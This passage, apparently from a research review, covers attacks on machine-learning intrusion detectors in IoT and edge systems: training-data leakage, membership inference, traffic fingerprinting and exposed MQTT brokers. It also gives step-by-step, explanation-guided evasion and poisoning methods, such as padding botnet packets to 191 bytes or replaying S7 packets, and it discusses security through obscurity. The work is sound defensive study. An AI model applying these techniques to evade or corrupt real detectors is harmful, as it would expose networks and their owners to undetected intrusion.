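A dishonest operator can also change the model to make it leak training records. In the attack by Diana and colleagues, the server gives many first-layer units the same weights but different biases, so that each unit responds only to records beyond a certain cutoff. The difference between two neighbouring units comes only from the records between their cutoffs. Over several rounds, the server moves the cutoffs closer together until only one record lies between them, and the division then returns that record exactly. An earlier version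 recovered up to 1,024 photographs from one batch in ten rounds.

The 2026 version adds an algebraic test of whether a gap contains exactly one record. The test is useful for numerical tables, such as traffic statistics, because a person can't recognise a failed reconstruction as they could with a photograph. With it, the researchers recovered exact records from large batches and knew which reconstructions were correct.

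Their attack assumes that a device computes one gradient over all its data and accepts any parameters it receives. An even newer attack, presented in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026), also assumes a single local step. Guo and colleagues consider dishonest-server attacks impractical because devices can detect the altered model, but this applies only to devices that check the model, and a cheap gateway may not.

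Where gradient inversion works, the server can target a chosen device because it knows who sent each update. Other participants normally can't do this, except in a very small federation. If there are only two members, each can subtract its own contribution from the shared result to obtain the other's update.

Even an uncertain privacy risk can stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended.

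### When did a record enter training?

Membership inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular record. It relies on models' tendency to be more confident, and make smaller errors, on records they trained on. The attacker must already have the record and learns only that someone used it. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that auditors can use the same test to show whether an organisation trained on data without consent.

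In a federated system, a positive result does not by itself identify a device. The attacker in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* can query the shared model but doesn't know which device held the record. A participant can mount a stronger attack by tracking how the model's confidence changes from round to round, and *United We Defend* (2026) tests several attacks of this kind. To find the device, an attacker needs source inference, which *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes as identifying a record's owner from the separate updates. Normally, only someone in the operator's position can do this.

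Researchers at University College Dublin extended membership inference to timing. Sandeepa, Siniarski and colleagues, in *Rec-Def*, consider virtual-reality headsets that jointly train an intrusion detector. If an attacker could tell when records of hostile traffic entered one headset's training, they would know when someone had attacked it, and might choose a similar time to try again. Their method works as follows:

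1. The attacker obtains a small sample of realistic traffic records and trains a generator to produce more.
2. The attacker slips some generated records into the training and keeps others out, which gives a set of records with known membership.
3. With these records, and with imitation models trained separately, the attacker trains a classifier to recognise members.
4. The attacker updates the classifier in every round, because an old one loses accuracy as the model changes.
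5. If a record looks like a non-member in one round and a member in a later one, the attacker concludes that it entered training in between.

The researchers simulated 50 devices with NSL-KDD, a standard set of network traffic records. The classifier recognised membership with 82 per cent accuracy in the first round they tested. The timing attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time in one experiment and 69 per cent in another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper defines the timing attack's success rate as the average of two rates, one before the record entered and one after, but elsewhere approximates it as their product, in which case guessing would score 25 per cent.

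Even 69 per cent accuracy would not help much in identifying when an attack happened. Suppose an attack hit a headset in one of ten intervals, and the method flags that interval 69 per cent of the time and each of the others 31 per cent of the time. It would flag about 3.5 intervals on average, and each flagged interval would have only about a 20 per cent chance of being the one with the attack.

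The researchers also dated records they had generated and inserted themselves, so the experiment did not test whether a real attack leaves a trace that someone else can date. The method needs the target device's own updates, so an attacker could in principle use it against a chosen device, but only by intercepting those updates or controlling the server. An operator who already receives alarm logs could learn the same thing more reliably by reading them.

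### Membership inference from explanations

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed for membership inference. In *XposedMIA*, Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues (2026) infer membership from the distance between a record and the model's decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Training often pushes the boundary away from the training records, so they tend to lie further from it than other records do. An attacker who sees only the predicted class has to find this distance by submitting many altered copies of the record, and the researchers cite a method that needs about 2,500 queries per record.

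One explanation can provide an estimate straight away. A counterfactual lies just across the boundary, so the attacker measures how far it is from the original record. LIME returns a local linear model with weights $e$ and constant $c$, which gives the distance for a record $u$ as

$$d=\frac{\lvert e\cdot u+c-0.5\rvert}{\lVert e\rVert}.$$

For example, with weights (0.3, 0.4), a constant of 0.1 and the record (1, 1), the local model gives 0.8, which is 0.3 above the cutoff of 0.5. The weights have length 0.5, so the distance is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

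The attacker compares this distance with a threshold. To set it, the attacker needs about 30 records whose membership is already known, or 20 to 30 from each group for counterfactuals. The same records show whether members lie further from the boundary or, as happens in some models, closer. After that, each new target takes one query. These are the shares of correct answers, where guessing would give about 50 per cent:

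| Training data | Features | With LIME | With the best counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping) | 600 | 85% | 95% |
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 64% | 82% |
| Location (places visited) | 446 | 71% | 80% |
| Adult (census) | 14 | Little separation | 51% |

The attack failed on the Adult data because that model performed about equally well on training records and new ones. The attack is therefore of little use against a model that has not overfitted its training data. Where the attack did work, even a missing explanation could suggest that a record was in the training data. On Texas-100, one method found a valid counterfactual for 96 per cent of records outside the training data but only 78 per cent of those in it.

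Hamdache and colleagues tested an ordinary online service, with no federated training or small devices. A gateway's owner could easily supply the labelled records needed, because they know which of their own records the gateway trained on. But the owner doesn't need the operator's explanations, so turning them off would mainly hinder an outside customer with a limited number of queries.

For a fleet of gateways, the result is mostly a loss of privacy. An attacker who has typical traffic from a rare medical device might learn that some household in the fleet owns one, but not which household.

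A report written for someone else can reveal more. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack in which customers use their own queries to learn how SHAP values relate to inputs, then reconstruct private inputs from another customer's report. The infected smart plug shows how an attribution can reveal an input. Its attribution for addresses contacted was 5, the weight was 0.5 and the average was 2. Anyone with the model can use that attribution to calculate 5 / 0.5 + 2 = 12 addresses per minute, even if the operator removed the reading from the report. An alarm report usually names the device and the time, so an attacker who steals one can use it against a chosen device.

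### Patterns in encrypted traffic

An outsider who can't get updates or reports may still be able to watch a device's traffic. Encryption hides the content of a packet but not its length, direction or timing. The household detector uses these properties to spot unusual traffic, and a listener outside the house can use them to recognise devices.

Most device traffic is now encrypted, but observers can still learn a good deal from it. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) found no type of device that sent more than 10 per cent of its traffic unencrypted. In *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), researchers recorded a smart home's encrypted wireless traffic as a neighbour could. They identified the general type of half the devices, partly from hardware addresses that reveal the manufacturer. Changes in traffic over the day also reflected human activity.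 One device was quiet until a burst at about 14:00, which the researchers thought might have been someone watching a video.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) lists other studies that inferred household activity, including one that used packet headers from 19 devices and one that used encrypted Wi-Fi traffic from 23 devices. Both took place in laboratories. Activity would probably be harder to infer in a block of flats, where traffic from hundreds of devices overlaps.

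Traffic analysis helps an attacker target a particular device because the listener often knows which home the signals come from. *Things that Matter* (2026), a study of the smart-home standard Matter, gives the example of an attacker who learns that a smart lock controls a door and then focuses on attacking that kind of lock. Regular quiet periods might also suggest when nobody is home. However, the attacker has to be within radio range or on the network path, and may not learn enough to pick a specific flaw. The neighbour study identified the maker of one device, TP-Link, but not the model.

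### Telemetry that anyone can read

People can read some telemetry remotely. Many IoT systems use MQTT, a protocol in which devices send messages to a server called a broker, which forwards them to subscribers. By default, MQTT doesn't encrypt messages, and a badly configured broker may let anyone subscribe to all of them.

*Security Analysis of a Communication Protocol* (2026) cites a survey that found about 425,000 public MQTT servers, 59 per cent of which accepted direct connections from strangers. Many let a subscriber receive everything, including locations, health data and information about firmware updates.

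The 59 per cent figure may overstate how many brokers a stranger could read. *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* (2024) reports connection tests on brokers found in 2022 through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment. In these tests, 12,071 brokers, or 4.80 per cent, answered with a code indicating that they required a username and password. That percentage implies a total of about 251,000 brokers, which is also 59 per cent of 425,000, so the two papers probably describe the same data. The brokers counted as accepting connections therefore seem to include some that asked for a password. Without encryption, a password gives limited protection because anyone who intercepts the connection can read the password.

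These counts are several years old, and some of the brokers may have been test systems. Still, an open broker lets an outsider see much of what the operator sees without attacking the learning system. If a gateway's messages include its location, software version and restart times, an outsider could look for homes that still run a version with a known flaw, then wait for a restart, when the detector is briefly off.

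## How do explanations help an attacker evade or poison a detector?

Explanations may let an attacker get past a detector while it is running, whereas an outsider who reads a gateway's telemetry might wait until the detector is off.

A toy detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds 1.0. An infected camera sends short packets, which contribute 0.8, and makes frequent connections, which contribute 0.4. The score of 1.2 triggers the alarm. If the malware's author pads the packets until the first contribution halves, the score falls to 0.8 and the alarm stays off. The author learned from the attribution which feature to change and in which direction. Padding is also the better change, because halving the second contribution would only lower the score to 1.0, right at the limit, and the malware would find new victims more slowly.

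If a detector uses only two features, an attacker could try changing each one, so a feature attribution saves at most one failed attempt. It could save many when the detector uses 40 features, and on a live network each failed attempt may raise an alarm.

An attribution can also lead an attacker to overlook a useful change. SHAP measures how far a feature has already moved the score, which can differ greatly from how far an attacker could move the score by changing that feature. Suppose the toy detector subtracts 0.5 from its score for every second that the pauses between packets exceed the average. The camera's pauses are average, so they contribute nothing and come last in the ranking, but one extra second would lower the score from 1.2 to 0.7.

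In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues distinguish attacks that use explanations, like this one, from attacks on the explanations themselves, like the poisoned heatmaps described earlier.

### One feature in every botnet packet

Alani, Mashatan and Miri (2023), in *Adversarial Explainability*, tested the idea on a detector for botnets, which are networks of infected devices under an attacker's remote control. Their data contained 919,920 packets from devices such as smart lights and cameras, and a quarter of the packets were malicious. The detector, an XGBoost model, classified each packet using seven features, including its length and port numbers. It was 99.77 per cent accurate and missed 0.29 per cent of malicious packets.

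The attack works as follows:

1. It computes SHAP attributions for every packet.
2. It picks the feature with the largest average attribution, ignoring signs. This was the frame length, the packet's total size in bytes, because botnets send many short packets.
3. Among the harmless packets, it finds the one in which that feature pushed the verdict hardest towards "harmless". That packet was 191 bytes long.
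4. It sets the length to 191 in all 228,251 malicious packets.

The detector then missed all of them. For the packet in step 3, the attribution for length was −6.79, measured in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the packet is malicious. Adding −6.79 divides the odds by $e^{6.79}$, or about 890, so a packet that the detector rated 99 per cent likely to be malicious would drop to about 10 per cent. In a model made of trees, however, a feature's contribution depends on the other features, so the same length may not have the same effect in a malicious packet, and the method was not guaranteed to succeed.

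The paper calls this a black-box attack because the SHAP calculation does not use the dataset's labels, but the term usually means that the attacker cannot see the model's internals. The researchers ran a version of SHAP designed for tree models on the trained detector itself, which requires white-box access. A black-box attacker would have to train a copy of the detector, compute attributions from the copy and hope that the result transferred to the original, which the experiment did not test.

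An attacker with the model may not need attributions. An ordinary Ethernet frame holds about 1,500 bytes at most, so the attacker could try every length. Longer frames generally pushed the verdict towards "harmless", so many other lengths might have worked as well as 191. The researchers did not test random lengths or random features. They cite an earlier botnet attack that used no explanations, moved eight features towards the averages of harmless traffic, and evaded detection 78 to 95 per cent of the time, though on different datasets.

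It is also unclear whether the altered packets would work. Alani and colleagues changed the frame length in a table and suggest that a botnet could reach the same length with padding. But they left another of the seven features, the length of the IP packet inside the frame, at its old value. Padding inside the IP packet would change both lengths, and nobody tested the detector on that combination. Padding outside it would change only the frame length, but a router would discard that padding when forwarding the packet. An attacker would also have to shorten or split malicious packets longer than 191 bytes.

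The household detector might also be harder to fool this way because it learns what each type of device normally sends. A length that is common across harmless traffic could still look strange coming from a smart plug.

### The inverse feature-mapping problem

The difficulty of finding real traffic that produces the desired feature values is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. Let $t$ be the malicious traffic, $\varphi$ the calculation that turns traffic into features, and $f$ the detector. An attack on the feature table looks for a change $\delta$ such that

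$$f(\varphi(t)+\delta)=\text{harmless}.$$

An attack on a real network has to find traffic $t'$ such that

$$f(\varphi(t'))=\text{harmless},\qquad t'\in A(t),$$

where $A(t)$ is the set of traffic that the attacker can send and that still does the attack's job. Often no traffic in that set has the features $\varphi(t)+\delta$.

Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, sort common features of IoT traffic by how much control an attacker has over them. An attacker can directly change how long an exchange lasts and how many packets and bytes the infected device sends, which also changes the totals and rates. They classify the replies, the protocol and the port numbers as features the attacker can't change.

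Suppose an infected device sends 100 packets in 10 seconds and receives 50 replies, a total rate of 15 packets per second. To lower the total rate to 10 without sending fewer packets, the attacker must stretch the exchange to 15 seconds. This also lowers the sending rate from 10 to 6.7 and the reply rate from 5 to 3.3. An attack that changed only the total rate in a table would produce values that no real exchange could have.

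Debicha and colleagues evaded IoT detectors within these limits without using explanations. Their attacker builds a similar network from public information, trains a substitute detector on that network's traffic, and prepares the attack against the substitute.

Attackers can also use explanations to alter traffic so that it evades a detector while the attack still works. *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025) tested password guessing and malicious web scripts by sending real traffic between two virtual machines. One detector was trained on IoT traffic. Its two top-ranked features for password guessing were the connection state and the service in use, which the attacker could not easily change. The researchers instead reduced the number of bytes sent, a lower-ranked feature, by closing the connection after every guess. The altered traffic evaded that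 detector every time, and the password guessing still worked. Across all the tests, between 95.7 and 100 per cent of the altered attacks evaded detection.

The method needs the detector's numerical scores for many inputs, which malware on a camera would not normally have access to. The researchers also did not compare their changes with unguided ones.

### Evading a Modbus detector

In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado (2026) tested several attacks in a laboratory electricity network. One detector monitored Modbus TCP, a protocol that industrial controllers use to exchange readings and commands. It used two classifiers, a random forest and a support vector machine, each with six features. Both relied most on the address in the Modbus message and the message's length.

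The attacker knew everything about the detector and changed only these two features, by up to 59 and 40 per cent of their ranges. These are the shares of malicious samples detected before and after the change:

| Attack | Support vector machine | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 94.8% → 0% | 94.8% → 1.0% |
| Data modification | 88.9% → 0% | 88.9% → 100% |
| Interception of messages | 0% → 0% | 5.6% → 0% |

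The changes hid the denial-of-service attack from both classifiers but made the random forest better at detecting data modification. The ranking correctly identified important features, but changing them in the same way for every attack was a mistake. An attacker who relies on an average ranking could make the same mistake and discover it only when the attack is detected.

Sánchez Collado also applied one fixed change to each of the 15 pairs of features. The pair that SHAP ranked highest did the most damage, which supports the ranking. But an attacker with the model could try all 15 pairs almost as easily as compute the attributions. A ranking would save much more work on a model with 640 features, which form 204,480 pairs.

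These changes, too, exist only in a table of features. The denial-of-service attack floods a controller with requests to open a connection. Such requests normally carry no Modbus message, so it is hard to see how an attacker would change the Modbus address in one. In real Modbus messages, a request to read a register must give a valid address, and changing the length of the data requires a matching change in the header. The dissertation discusses these constraints and presents its attack on the detector as a baseline rather than a working exploit.

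### Guided and unguided evasion

*When Explanations Help Attackers*, by Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, gives the clearest comparison with random changes, although its traffic came from a centrally controlled computer network, not from IoT devices. The detector uses six features of each of the first ten packets in an exchange, 60 values in total. SHAP ranked the fourth packet's time-to-live highest. Time-to-live is a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually disappear.

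Changing that single value made the detector miss 94 of 100 malicious exchanges that were not used in the ranking. An attacker who changed up to three randomly chosen values, one at a time, succeeded in 54 of 100. If each random try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 23 per cent, and the attacker would need about 11 tries to reach a 94 per cent success rate. Each try meant testing many settings of one feature and checking the detector's verdict on each, which an outsider may be unable to do.

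The ranking also exposed a flaw that matters to auditors. Most harmless exchanges had a time-to-live of 128, a common default, but no malicious ones did. The detector may have learned which operating systems the test machines used, much as the detectors Hakim and colleagues studied learned from missing ports.

A feature's attribution did not always show how useful it was to the attacker. Packet direction received 11 to 27 per cent of the total attribution, but changing it never altered a verdict. TCP flags, small markers in a packet's header, received very little attribution, yet random changes to them succeeded every time in several of the packets. These results come from at most 300 random tries spread over 60 values, so each value was tested only a few times.

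*Minimal but Lethal*, by Siqueira, Lui and colleagues, compares guided and unguided attacks on a detector for medical IoT devices. The detector's 39 features combined network traffic with readings such as temperature and heart rate. The attacker received the model and training data from an insider. The guided attack changed one feature chosen with SHAP. The unguided attack, HopSkipJump, used only the detector's verdicts and searched for a small change across many features.

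| Malicious samples | Missed without changes | Missed after guided attack | Missed after HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 with altered data | 2 | 196 | 196 |
| 240 with spoofed messages | 66 | 205 | 240 |

The paper's text puts the guided attack's success rate on spoofing at 93 per cent, but the published counts work out to 85 per cent. The unguided attack did at least as well in both cases, so explanations did not increase the attacker's success here, but they did reduce the number of features the attacker had to change from many to one.

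A change to a single feature is usually easier to reproduce in real traffic. For the spoofed messages, the feature was the source port, which a sender can choose. For the altered data, it was the sender's data rate, which depends on the number of bytes and the duration, but Siqueira and colleagues changed the rate without changing either. They also shifted another highly ranked feature, the gap between reply packets, but no shift they tried affected detection of altered data.

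Changing fewer features may also make an attack harder to spot. Chung and Han (2026), in *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, restricted a standard gradient attack to the most influential features of industrial IoT traffic. The restricted attack was competitive in success with attacks that could change every feature, and its altered samples were less unusual than theirs as measured by an autoencoder. Sharma and colleagues' alarm might still catch such an attack because it checks the pattern of attributions.

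In all of these comparisons, the researchers computed the attributions from the models rather than using explanations that an operator had published. An attacker who has the model can do the same, and for that attacker explanations mainly reduce the number of changes an attack needs. The difference between 54 and 94 per cent suggests that an attacker without the model could gain more from published explanations, but that attacker would still need to learn how far to change each feature.

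### Poisoning a power-quality classifier

An attacker can also use explanations to choose which training data to corrupt. Sánchez Collado tested this on a neural network that sorts recordings of electrical signals into 17 classes, one normal and 16 with disturbances such as spikes. Each recording has 640 features. The attacker wants the network to classify disturbances as normal, which would hide faults from the operator.

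The attack adds random noise to chosen features in the training data. SHAP, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers, each selected the top quarter of the features. Some versions of the attack changed only the features on which the methods agreed. After retraining the network, the researcher tested it on clean signals.

| How the attacker chose the features | Features changed | Accuracy | Disturbances classified as normal |
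|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 98.2% | 26 |
| SHAP and LRP agreed | 43 | 97.1% | 276 |
| All three methods agreed | 15 | 97.7% | 96 |
| SHAP alone | 160 | 79.7% | 1,056 |
| At random | 160 | 69.5% | 1,063 |

In this experiment, the guided attack's advantage was that it was harder to notice. Changing the 43 features raised the number of targeted errors from 26 to 276 but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points, which an operator watching overall accuracy could easily miss. The random attack caused almost four times as many targeted errors as the guided one, but it lowered accuracy by 29 points, which any routine test would reveal.

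The comparison can't show how much of that advantage came from the explanations, because the random attack changed nearly four times as many features. Changing fewer features would probably preserve accuracy however the attacker chose them, so a fair control would have changed 43 random features. When both attacks changed 160 features, SHAP and random choice caused almost the same number of targeted errors, although accuracy was about ten points higher with SHAP.

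The guided result also had a standard deviation of 372 errors, larger than its average of 276, so some runs must have done far more damage than others. With roughly 1,450 test signals in each class, 276 errors amount to about one disturbance in 85.

Many of the random attack's targeted errors may have had little to do with the choice of features. In one published run, 1,425 of the 1,738 targeted errors came from a single class of brief spikes, the class most similar to normal signals. Noise in many places could make these spikes harder to distinguish from normal signals.

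### A fairer comparison

The dissertation includes a better-controlled test on a detector for Sampled Values, a protocol that carries current and voltage measurements in substations. The attacker added noise to eight features, chosen either at random or with SHAP. Without poisoning, the detector classified 81 malicious or faulty samples as normal. The number rose to 97 with random features and to 194 with features chosen by SHAP, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. Poisoning therefore added 113 of these errors when SHAP was used, compared with 16 when the features were random.

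This is good evidence that knowing the important features can help a poisoner, but the attacker didn't need SHAP to find them. A simpler ranking that a random forest produces as a by-product of training led to 197 errors. Combining rankings gave mixed results. Five features that all the methods agreed on produced 180 errors, but for unclear reasons, sets of eight drawn from the combined lists of two or more methods produced 77 to 83, about the same as no attack.

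Neither random nor guided poisoning made a second detector, for control messages in substations, classify any attack as normal.

All these experiments trained a model in one place. In a federated fleet, an attacker could corrupt data only on the gateways it controls, and the other gateways' updates would dilute the effect.

### Poison made from real packets and signals

Random noise in a table may not correspond to anything a sensor could record. Another of the dissertation's poisoning attacks avoids this problem by replaying real packets. It targets a detector for S7, a protocol that Siemens controllers use. The detector counts the packets in each minute and how often each 15-byte ending occurs. The attacker has learned this from an insider and proceeds as follows:

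1. The attacker watches the network, replays harmless packets and notes whether the operator responds, for example by restarting equipment.
2. The attacker trains a copy of the detector on these observations.
3. SHAP, LIME and LRP show which features the copy relies on. The most important is the number of packets per minute, followed by an ending that belongs to a harmless read request.
4. While the operator collects training data, the attacker replays packets with that ending.

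The controllers accept the packets because they are genuine, and the packet count rises along with the count of endings. Increases of 1, 3 and 5 per cent lowered the detector's accuracy from 98.9 per cent to 92.4, 70.1 and 68.4 per cent respectively. Attacks make up 62 per cent of the dataset, so a detector that raised an alarm every minute would do almost as well as this one did at 5 per cent. The detector had learned to rely on an irrelevant packet ending, the kind of weakness that the dissertation's moving-target defence tries to remove. The experiment did not include replays of randomly chosen packets, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

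The other attack targets clocks. The explanation methods ranked timestamps among the Sampled Values detector's most important features, and substations often take their time from satellites. Earlier work had shown that false satellite signals could shift a commercial time server's clock. Sánchez Collado applied shifts of the same size to the recorded timestamps and recalculated the gaps between messages to match. When the clock drifted by 50 nanoseconds per second, the retrained detector's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 93.3 per cent. A much slower drift of one microsecond per hour lowered it to 97.7 per cent.

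Unlike many changes to a feature table, these shifts are physically possible, although the experiment simulated them in recorded data. An attacker who knew that the detector used timestamps might have chosen to target the clock even without an explanation.

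## Does keeping the system secret protect it?

Attackers in several of these experiments did more damage when they knew which features a detector relied on, so an operator might want to hide everything about the detector. Cryptographers have distrusted this approach since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs advised them to assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works. His principle is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except the key, a secret value that its users can change. Anderson calls the key "a temporary variable" in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*.

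Everyone who builds, sells or repairs a cipher machine learns something about its design, and any of them may leak it. An army that relied on a secret design would then have to replace every machine, whereas an army that loses a key only has to issue a new one.

### Keys and designs in a learning system

Some parts of an edge learning system are easy to replace, like a key, while others are closer to a design.

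| Part | Closer to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds, which determine choices such as which gateways to inspect | A key | The operator can draw a new seed every round |
| Private test set | An expensive key | The operator can replace it, but must collect and label new data |
| Alarm threshold | A weak key | The operator can change it quickly, but attackers can often work it out |
| Aggregation rule | A design | Only a few rules work well, so attackers have few to guess from |
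| Architecture | A design | Every participant needs it, and a new one means training again |
| Weights held by every device | A design | One leak exposes the whole fleet |

Keeping a threshold secret gives weak protection because an attacker learns from each wrong guess. If the threshold has 100 possible values, an attacker who can see whether an alarm goes off can halve the range with each try and find the threshold in at most seven. In contrast, a wrong guess at a cryptographic key rules out only that key, and a 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible values.

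Hiding the aggregation rule has a similar weakness, because an attacker using XFED can poison a model without knowing the rule. An operator who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would publish the rule and the architecture for reviewers to examine, and keep the seeds and test sets private.

### When does disclosure help defenders?

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, asked how far Kerckhoffs's advice applies outside cryptography. Swire (2004), in *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, describes several settings where "no security through obscurity" is probably wrong. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

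| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military | Information sharing |

For the gateways, the location of a decoy device would belong in the military box, because publishing it would ruin the decoy without teaching defenders anything. A newly discovered flaw would belong under information sharing, because other operators need to know about it but attackers could use it too. The model ranks these effects only as high or low, as Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out, so people can disagree about where a disclosure belongs.

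In an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but the next one will walk around it. Secrecy works best when attackers can try only once, learn little from the attempt, and can't share what they learn. Firewalls and mass-market software meet none of these conditions, because attackers can probe them easily and often, see what works, and post the results online.

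Surveillance is different, because an intruder can walk past a hidden camera without learning that it exists. Swire groups intrusion detection with surveillance and concludes that openness suits it less than it suits firewalls. The household detector does the same job as the camera, but the operator distributes it like mass-market software, so a gateway's owner can study it for months.

Defenders can also keep changing the system. Swire suggests changing defences at random and shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. Sánchez Collado tested a related moving-target defence, which makes a detector rely on more features and removes fragile correlations. It made detectors for electricity networks more robust with little overhead. But variety among learned models helps only if attacks don't transfer between them, and the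 image attacks by Xiong and colleagues transferred almost every time when the models had no defence.

### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, proved in 2002 that openness helps attackers and defenders equally under ideal conditions. The proof uses a standard model of software testing in which testers find the most obvious flaws first and developers fix each one immediately. After $t$ tests, the chance that the next test reveals a flaw is about $K/t$, where $K$ depends on the quality of the original code.

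Suppose secrecy makes flaws $\lambda$ times harder to find. If it hinders only attackers, their chance of success per attempt falls to $K/(\lambda t)$. But if the testers also worked without access to the code, their $t$ tests achieved only as much as $t/\lambda$ tests with access. The attacker's chance is then

$$\frac{K}{\lambda\,(t/\lambda)}=\frac{K}{t},$$

which is the same as for an open system. Attackers find each flaw more slowly, but the testers have left more flaws for them to find.

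Many companies are somewhere in between, because their staff can read the code but outside testers can't. If staff run $s$ tests and outsiders run $u$, then by the same reasoning the attacker's chance is $K/(\lambda s+u)$ for a closed system and $K/(s+u)$ for an open one. Anderson cites an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. With $\lambda=5$ and 10,000 staff tests, secrecy lowers the attacker's chance by only about 4 per cent if outsiders run a million tests whether or not the code is open. If outsiders run none, secrecy lowers it by 80 per cent, and opening the code would have to attract 40,000 outside tests to lower it as much.

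### What changes for small devices

A specialised gateway may get very little outside review, which by this arithmetic favours secrecy. But a lack of review can also let serious flaws survive for years. Anderson's example is the processors that banks use to protect PINs. They had been around for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had paid attention to their rather obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

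Slow patching breaks the assumption that developers fix flaws immediately. Anderson observed that most network attacks at the time used flaws that were already public and already had patches. He also describes security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that disclosing and fixing a flaw may do more harm than good, because if a product has many unrelated flaws, fixing one barely makes it harder to attack, while disclosure makes every unpatched copy an easy target.

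*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* supports part of this argument. It compared attacks on software flaws after full disclosure with attacks on flaws after more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack. A patch may also reveal the flaw it fixes. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, argues that language models have made it much easier to work out what a public patch fixes, and suggests that projects may need to disguise the reason for a change.

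Identical devices and physical access both weaken secrecy, because an attacker can buy one gateway and practice attacks at home on the model the whole fleet runs.

Whether secrecy protects a system depends largely on whether the operator can still reach the devices. Swire concludes that secrecy suits organisations that can identify their defenders and order them to install a fix, while disclosure helps more when many outsiders use the system and nobody can identify them or give them orders. An operator that updates its own gateways can more easily fix a flaw quietly. A manufacturer that has sold a million cameras and lost contact with the buyers may have to announce the flaw, because it has no other way to tell owners to unplug them.

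Anderson's theorem concerns software flaws and may not hold for evasion. Anderson describes an extreme case of a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who spent a million hours testing would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of having found that flaw. Evasion probably resembles this case, since there are a great many ways to alter traffic and blocking one may leave the others open.

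### Hiding the gradient

Machine-learning researchers have good evidence about one kind of secrecy, hiding a model's gradient. Many attacks follow the gradient to find a change that fools the model, so some defences make the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference, all meant to withstand attackers with white-box access, and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. The paper identified three ways of hiding gradients and presented attacks that overcome each one.

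The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains the three methods. A defence can add a step with no usable gradient, randomise the model or its input so that the gradient keeps changing, or run the network repeatedly so that the gradient becomes enormous or vanishes.

Suppose, for example, that the gateway rounds the number of addresses contacted per minute to the nearest ten before scoring it. Reducing 12 to 11 changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it gets stuck. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, see that fewer addresses would lower the score, and try 4, which the gateway rounds to zero. If the defence uses randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

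It can be hard to tell whether a defence owes its success to hidden gradients. Researchers had been using a list of five warning signs to check for this. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise to a network and found that the list does not describe every case, so a defence can pass the test and still fail against an attack designed for it.

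These results are a warning about defences tested only against standard attacks, such as the attribution-based alarm by Sharma and colleagues. They are weaker evidence against hiding the weights themselves, because the attackers in the 2018 study had the whole model and could reconstruct what the defence concealed, which an outsider without a copy can't do.

### When people adapt to the rule

A common argument for hiding a rule is that people will game it once they know it. If a bank publishes how it scores loan applicants, some may open extra credit cards just to raise their score. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers that anticipate this behaviour. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when a bank uses such a classifier but keeps it secret.

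In their model, the bank's rule $f$ gives each applicant +1 for approval or −1 for denial. An applicant with features $x$ can change them to $u$ at a cost $c(x,u)$, and picks the change that maximises

$$f(u)-c(x,u).$$

Approval is worth 2 more than denial, so no applicant gives up more than 2 to get it. If the bank keeps its rule $f$ secret, applicants estimate it from other people's results and respond to their estimate, $\hat f$. The bank doesn't know $\hat f$ and has designed its rule for applicants who know $f$. The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to $\hat f$ minus its error rate when they respond to $f$. If the price is positive, the bank would make fewer errors by publishing the rule.

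Suppose that applicants with a score of at least 50 are creditworthy, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. The bank sets the bar at 60. If it publishes the bar, applicants from 50 to 59 raise their scores to 60 and those below 50 can't, so the bank lends to every creditworthy applicant and no one else.

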